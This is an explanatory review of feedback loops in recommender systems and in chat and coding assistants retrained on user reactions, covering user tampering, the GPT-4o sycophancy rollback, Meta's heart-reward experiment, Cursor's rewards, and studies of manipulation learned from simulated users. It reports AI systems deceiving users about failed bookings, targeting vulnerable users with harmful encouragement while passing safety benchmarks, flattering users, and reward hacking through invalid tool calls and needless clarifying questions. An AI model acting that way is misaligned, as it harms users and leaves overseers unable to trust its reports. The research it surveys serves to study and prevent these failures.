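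Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. In weak degeneracy, interest eventually passes any limit but may come back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. In strong degeneracy, interest eventually passes any limit and stays beyond it. This also requires that steps are limited in size and that, far from the middle, interest moves outwards on average by at least some fixed amount per step. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever and that showing one item does not affect interest in another.

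The stronger condition rules out people who get bored. In a simple linear version of the model,

μ_next = (1 + k)μ + b

interest normally runs away if k is above zero but settles at a fixed level if k is between −2 and 0. Someone who tires of cookery videos after a week fits the second case. The mathematics shows what follows from each kind of user, but not which kind is common.

The recommender affects how fast interests degenerate. In a simulation that showed the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, interests drifted most slowly under random recommendations. They drifted faster under two bandit algorithms, and faster still under a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly and showed the top five, so more accurate prediction made the problem worse. Adding a little random error to the perfect predictions sped up the drift further, because it found items in which interest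 could grow more quickly. Larger errors slowed the drift.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a stock of items that grows at least linearly with time, so that the system doesn't have to keep repeating any item. Video platforms constantly receive new videos, but these help only if the recommender shows them, and in one test Kuaishou's new recommender gave new videos far fewer views. New videos also don't help if the user's interest is in a category, because a thousand new videos about the same conspiracy theory would count as one item in this model. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends this line of work to users whose interests also shift at random.

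### More alike, with the same preferences

A feedback loop can also change what people do without changing what they want. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose true preferences never changed. At each step the platform added ten new items, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they paid more attention to items near the top of the list, and tenth place carried about 16% of the weight of first place.

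The team measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If Ana and Ben each watched ten videos and had four in common, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often see the same things, so the team compared each result with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which ranked items by their true value to each user.

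When the simulated platform trained its recommender only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step on behaviour that its earlier recommendations had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. This happened with all four ordinary methods tested, including one that ranked items by popularity and one that used people's social connections. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour. People with unusual tastes may therefore be harmed the most.

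In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials of each recommender, and got qualitatively similar results. A programming error in the original is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the rebuilt version makes the same assumptions about people. Chaney and colleagues also found in a preliminary test that reweighting the data could make users less alike and raise their utility. This suggests that much of the problem came from treating reactions to recommendations as free choices, which is the fault that YouTube's off-policy correction addresses.

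The two models also show why a narrowing feed is weak evidence of preference shift, because the feed narrows in both but people's interests change only in the first. In the second, people would choose differently as soon as they had a better list.

### What looking ahead adds

In an invented example, a user visits a site today and tomorrow, and the site shows her one video each time. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a local news video on either day. Her chance of clicking on a conspiracy video is 40% today. Tomorrow it will be 70% if she saw one today and 40% if she didn't.

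A myopic policy, with a discount factor γ of 0, compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the news. Tomorrow it makes the same comparison and shows the news again, so her preferences don't change. A policy with γ = 0.9 compares the two-day totals:

news, then news: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95

conspiracy, then conspiracy: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.03

The recommender shows the user the conspiracy video today, although she is less likely to click on it, because watching it will change her interest tomorrow. With these numbers, any discount factor γ above 0.5 leads to the same choice.

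The myopic policy doesn't change her interests only because she starts out more likely to click on news. If she had begun with a 51% chance of clicking on the conspiracy video, the myopic policy would have shown it and changed her interests too. But only the far-sighted policy will give up clicks today to change her interests.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ to zero, a seemingly simple safeguard, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its incoming data. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads drivers to avoid the predicted crash. It is a problem when an algorithm meant to predict users' clicks improves its score by making the users more predictable.

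Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner can act on. In the example above, the incentive to show the conspiracy video exists under either policy because showing the video would produce more clicks in total. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not find it even with unlimited training, and revealed to one that would.

They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

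| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore always defect. Cooperation is the warning sign that the learner is giving up present reward to change its future situation.

Ordinary learners with γ = 0 almost always defected. The team then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. Many learners now cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them. Selection had the same effect as planning, although none of the learners planned ahead. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons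 made cooperation more likely.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed even without the outer selection. With γ = 0, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its present choice usually matched its previous one, so it credited present cooperation with rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

These results support the earlier concern about the outer cycle of A/B tests. Engineers who keep the version that brings the most people back are, like population-based training, selecting among learners over a longer period than each learner optimizes for. The comparison is loose because population-based training copies whole models after a few steps, while a firm usually compares a few designs over weeks, but the longer period also gives users more time to change.

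The team also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user raised that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but also faster and larger changes in users' interests and in who used the site. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%, so weaker learners did not exploit the incentive to change users. Both kinds of change would have happened to some extent anyway, because the simulator was built so that recommendations caused them.

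As a remedy, the team moved learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from one learner's changes to a copy went to another learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. Google used a similar idea for a different purpose in its advertising experiments, where it gave some users a new version for only one day. Judging changes on such users would stop a firm from selecting versions that gradually change people, but it would also have hidden that people were learning to ignore advertisements. A firm therefore can't easily avoid rewarding slow changes in its users while still detecting the harmful ones.

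### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to describe the far-sighted case. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The recommender has identical records for both, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A realistic model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions and interests.

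Recommendations can influence that variable, which gives two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → reaction → reward

recommendation → opinions → later reaction → later reward

The designers want the policy to gain reward through the first. If it can also gain reward through the second, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". A policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect opinions. By this definition, the far-sighted policy in the two-day example exploits user tampering and the myopic one does not.

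Learning to change users differs from reward tampering, in which a system changes how its reward is calculated. Here a click is still worth one point, but the recommender changes the person who clicks. Most proposed fixes for reward tampering therefore don't carry over. One that might is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. But if someone developed an interest in politics on their own, such a system would keep treating them as uninterested.

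In the accompanying simulation, a recommender recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Four other users range from moderate left to strong right. A built-in assumption is that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

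Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each opposing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by 1.2. Showing only left-wing articles would produce an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing four right-wing articles first would produce only 0.4 clicks on average, but would raise the chance to its maximum. The other 26 recommendations would then produce an average of 19.5 clicks.

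Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists what they preferred, since the simulator gave it no way to polarise them. The same pattern appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

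A much cruder policy, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then used whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as an added concern, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result could also be encouraging, since a firm might be able to avoid tampering without losing much engagement.

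The result depends heavily on the assumption about opposing articles. An experiment on social media users gives that assumption some support, though Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they greatly simplified it. But when Liu and colleagues randomly gave people balanced or slanted YouTube recommendations, they detected no substantial effect on hostility towards the other party. If opposing articles have little effect on most people, showing those articles would only lose the recommender clicks.

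Others could deliberately use such methods to manipulate users. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr says the thesis does not aim to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

### Predicting and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that firms estimate how a new policy would change users' preferences before launching it. The method uses ordinary logs of what users saw and chose to train a neural network that predicts a user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can check these predictions directly, so the method also assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the network until its predicted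 preferences, combined with this rule, reproduce the recorded choices.

The network can then simulate a policy that has never been live. It predicts a user's preferences, the new policy offers some items, and the simulated user picks one. The program adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. Over many runs, this shows how the policy would tend to change users' preferences.

Deciding whether the change is bad requires something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use two references, the user's initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts". They ask how much the chosen items would have been worth to the user under each set of preferences:

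penalised objective = value under the preferences the policy produces + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

Their experiments give the three terms equal weight. In the two-day example, the conspiracy plan scores 1.03 on the first term. It scores 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76 on the second, which uses her initial preferences. If a random recommender would show conspiracy videos half the time, her average chance of clicking on one tomorrow would be 55%, so the plan scores 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.90 on the third. Its total is about 2.69. The news plan scores 0.95 on each term, for a total of 2.85, so the penalised policy shows the news.

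The team tested the method on simulated users whose preferences could move towards two points where their choices became less random. These are the average results when training and evaluation used the simulator's true rules.

| Policy | Value under resulting preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
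| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but judged by users' initial preferences, its selections were worthless on average. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning, a drop few firms would accept without pressure.

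In practice, a firm would have to rely on the learned model instead of the true rules. The team trained both versions of the reinforcement-learning policy inside that model, and the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. The model's estimates ranked the two policies correctly, but they put the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than twice its real value, which made it look much less harmful than it was.

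### The choice of baseline

If chess lessons replace conspiracy videos in the two-day example, all the numbers stay the same. The penalised policy would therefore not introduce someone to a hobby she might be glad to have found. Krueger and colleagues argue for removing the incentive to change people rather than rewarding a system for keeping them as they are, since good arguments and evidence also change people. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will block some harmless changes and describe it as a cautious choice.

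Neither of their baselines is neutral. If the baseline is users' initial preferences, every change is suspect, including changes that have nothing to do with the recommender. If it is random recommendations, the baseline depends on what creators upload, so on a site full of conspiracy videos, a growing taste for them would count as natural.

Asking users whether they welcome the change doesn't fully solve this. Caleb Cain, the viewer whose YouTube history The New York Times examined, would probably have approved of his new politics in 2016 but disapproved of them in 2014 and 2019. A firm could ask people in advance which interests they would like to develop and exempt those from the penalty. That would protect the chess lessons, but not interests that users didn't anticipate.

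### How far the simulations apply to live systems

The simulations in which preferences shift all assume that recommendations can shift them, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to do so. These simulations show that common algorithms can find and exploit a way to change users if one exists, but not how often one exists or how strong it is.

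Deployed systems also optimise over shorter periods than the word "long-term" suggests. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counted at most ten hours of later rewards, and Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 rewards one video at a time. Such short horizons give a system little direct incentive to change someone's politics over several weeks. It could still learn to change their mood within an evening, and the outer cycle of testing runs over much longer periods. Spotify's podcast recommender had a longer horizon of 60 days and was meant to build habits.

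In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of unwanted influence in practice had "yet to be measured". The experiment on X has since measured some influence on political opinions, but the policy it tested is not known to plan ahead. YouTube's test of SlateQ compared a far-sighted policy with a myopic one on real users, but Ie and colleagues reported the effects on users' engagement, not on their preferences.

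A platform could combine the two kinds of test. It would give random groups either a myopic or a far-sighted policy, with the same reward, for several months. It would then show both groups the same feed, as Google did after its early advertising tests. If the groups still chose different things, the policies had changed their users differently. To find out whether the far-sighted policy had given up immediate reward to cause this, the platform could search its logs for recommendations that it expected people to ignore but that made later ones more successful. Some of these would be attempts to learn what a user likes, so the platform would also need to check whether the user's choices changed afterwards.

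## Assistants trained on user reactions: ChatGPT and Cursor

Some products that generate their output, instead of choosing it from a catalogue, are also retrained on how users react to it. Some users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT rate its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company can train the next version on those ratings. Cursor, a code editor, suggests changes and records whether the programmer accepts them.

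The comparison with recommenders is limited because an assistant writes its own content. A feed can show flattery only if a person has already posted some, while a language model can write it for a single user in reply to what she has just said. When Facebook began to reward comments, publishers and political parties needed time to change what they wrote, whereas training an assistant on user reactions changes its writing directly.

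Assistants also get far fewer reactions than TikTok does. TikTok can measure viewing time for every video, but users give a heart to only about 0.1% of the replies from Meta's chatbot, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). But many questions have right and wrong answers, so firms can reward correctness as well as popularity.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

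In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattering or agreeable answers. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

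OpenAI's longer account describes how it trains such updates. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. As described, the rewards apply to single replies, not to what users do over the following weeks. This is reinforcement learning only in the looser sense, as in Kuaishou's OneRec-V2.

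The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a new reward can change which reply wins even if the old ones stay the same. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the total reward is

other rewards + w × chance of a thumbs-up

Suppose a reply's total reward is its score from the other rewards plus w times its chance of a thumbs-up. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the other rewards and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. When w is 0.5, the candid reply has the higher total (1.05 to 0.95), but raising w to 1 puts the enthusiastic reply ahead (1.4 to 1.3). OpenAI has not published the weights it gives to its rewards.

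OpenAI suspects that something like this happened, but is less certain about the causes than about the events. It states as fact that it added the reward and launched the update after good test results, despite some testers' doubts. It only "believes" that the new reward, together with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

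In the first account, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, attributes the weakening to the thumbs reward alone, which goes further than the second account. To show this, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two, and neither account reports such a test.

Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI therefore used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge the result, as Facebook did with "meaningful social interactions", so more flattery could look like an improvement. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before launch tracked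 sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". The Decoder, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that it had won the A/B tests because users returned more often. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it has acknowledged. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to its metrics than to its testers' concerns.

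The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The episode is strong evidence that an A/B test can favour a version the firm soon considers harmful. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that. If it measured it by return visits, a similar update might pass again.

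### A measured case at Meta

Han and colleagues provide the controlled comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can add to a reply. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and used its prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The approach draws on recommender systems, and the paper cites ByteDance's *Monolith* as one precedent.

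The team then gave three versions of the chatbot to random groups of users, with at least a million prompts per group. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore made the chatbot say goodbye more often. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, such as when a user typed gibberish. This is reward hacking of a learned reward, the risk that *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* raises about Kuaishou's earlier system.

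Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but goodbyes nearly tripled at the lower weight too. Because the groups were randomly assigned and only one weight changed, this is good evidence that rewarding a popular reaction can make an assistant both more popular and less helpful. But the helpfulness score came from another learned model, not from the users in the live test.

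### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same kind of training could produce worse faults than flattery and needless goodbyes, using simulated rather than real users. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier proposed penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences.

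The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. It talked to users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. Training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the cycle then began again with the new model. The team used four kinds of conversation:

- A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs.
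- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails with an error that the user can't see.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks about politics in a way that reveals their opinions.

When every simulated user gave feedback that favoured bad behaviour, the model learned that behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

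Real users vary, so the team made only some of the simulated users in the therapy chats "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

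An example with invented figures shows why training favours targeting. Suppose honest advice earns an average rating of 0.3 from gameable users and 0.8 from the rest, while encouragement earns 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

honest with everyone: 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.790

encouraging with everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

encouraging only with gameable users: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802

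Targeting earns the most, but the average rises by only 1.5%, so a firm that looked at the average would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem. With 2% of users gameable, the model scored about the same on these tests after training as before.

The team tried two remedies. They added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats but made the models look safer on benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

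These results depend on simulated feedback that Williams and colleagues designed, and they concede that their set-up for first-time harmful behaviour is unrealistic. Like the simulations of user tampering in recommenders, theirs does not show how common the vulnerability is. The harm arose in conversations of only one or two turns, so it did not require long-term planning. Exploratory runs of up to ten turns did not significantly increase harm, though training was unstable.

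*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four tasks with 11 models and a different training method. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Selective exploitation appeared again, but its relation to model size varied by task. In therapy chats, larger models exploited gameable users less (rank correlation −0.84). In advice about first-time behaviour and in political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72).

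Further tests traced the difference largely to two features of the therapy task, which cast the model as a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability. In the other advice task, the model had to infer from a user's writing style that she wanted approval, and larger models were better at this. Safety training also mattered. Two mid-sized models without it exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

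The training method may explain why some models resisted. Williams and colleagues trained on the highest-rated and lowest-rated of many conversations, so a rare harmful reply could influence training if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so training could reinforce only what a model already wrote fairly often. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they say it is unknown whether the results extend to the most advanced models or to real human feedback.

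### What real users approve of

Both simulations assume that some people reward replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

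In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the simulations' main assumption but does not show that training on thumbs ratings caused the behaviour. People who submit ratings may also differ from other users.

Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before sending would not have reflected that regret. Asking users later would not always help either, because most of those who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, and had apparently acted on it, still expressed the belief afterwards.

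### When Cursor should suggest nothing

Cursor's rewards are easier to examine because the company has published a simplified version of them. Its Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains the feature. The account is Cursor's own, and no outsider has checked its results.

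Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In the published example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1. More generally, if the reward for acceptance is a and the penalty for rejection is b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%. The model does not have to output p. Cursor trains it with a policy-gradient method, like the one in YouTube's REINFORCE recommender.

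Cursor releases each new version to users and trains on their fresh reactions, whereas YouTube reweighted old logs. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and over 400 million requests a day provide plenty of data. The published formula is a simplified version in which a suggestion does not affect the later state of the code, so it is closer to a contextual bandit than to full reinforcement learning. The real reward also takes into account the length of a suggestion and the chance to show further ones.

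Jain and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer interruptions for the same number of accepted suggestions is an improvement if the accepted code is equally good. The simplified reward doesn't measure code quality, because a suggestion with a hidden bug earns the full 0.75 once a programmer accepts it.

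### Loopholes in the coding agent's reward

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In an A/B test, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results also come from the vendor's own report, which gives no margins of error.

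The engineers also describe two cases of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. As an invented example, if a task had a 20% chance of earning +1 and an 80% chance of earning −1, a real attempt would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

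In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. The engineers changed the reward and say this stabilised the behaviour, but they do not publish the new formula. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion. Composer's user has asked for a change, and the original reward did not account for the failure to make one.

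Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, since people trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for code, where a missing edit is obvious, but less convincing for advice, because a user may be pleased when ChatGPT praises a bad plan. Even at Cursor, engineers found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a measure separate from the reward. OpenAI had no equivalent measure of flattery when it launched the April update.
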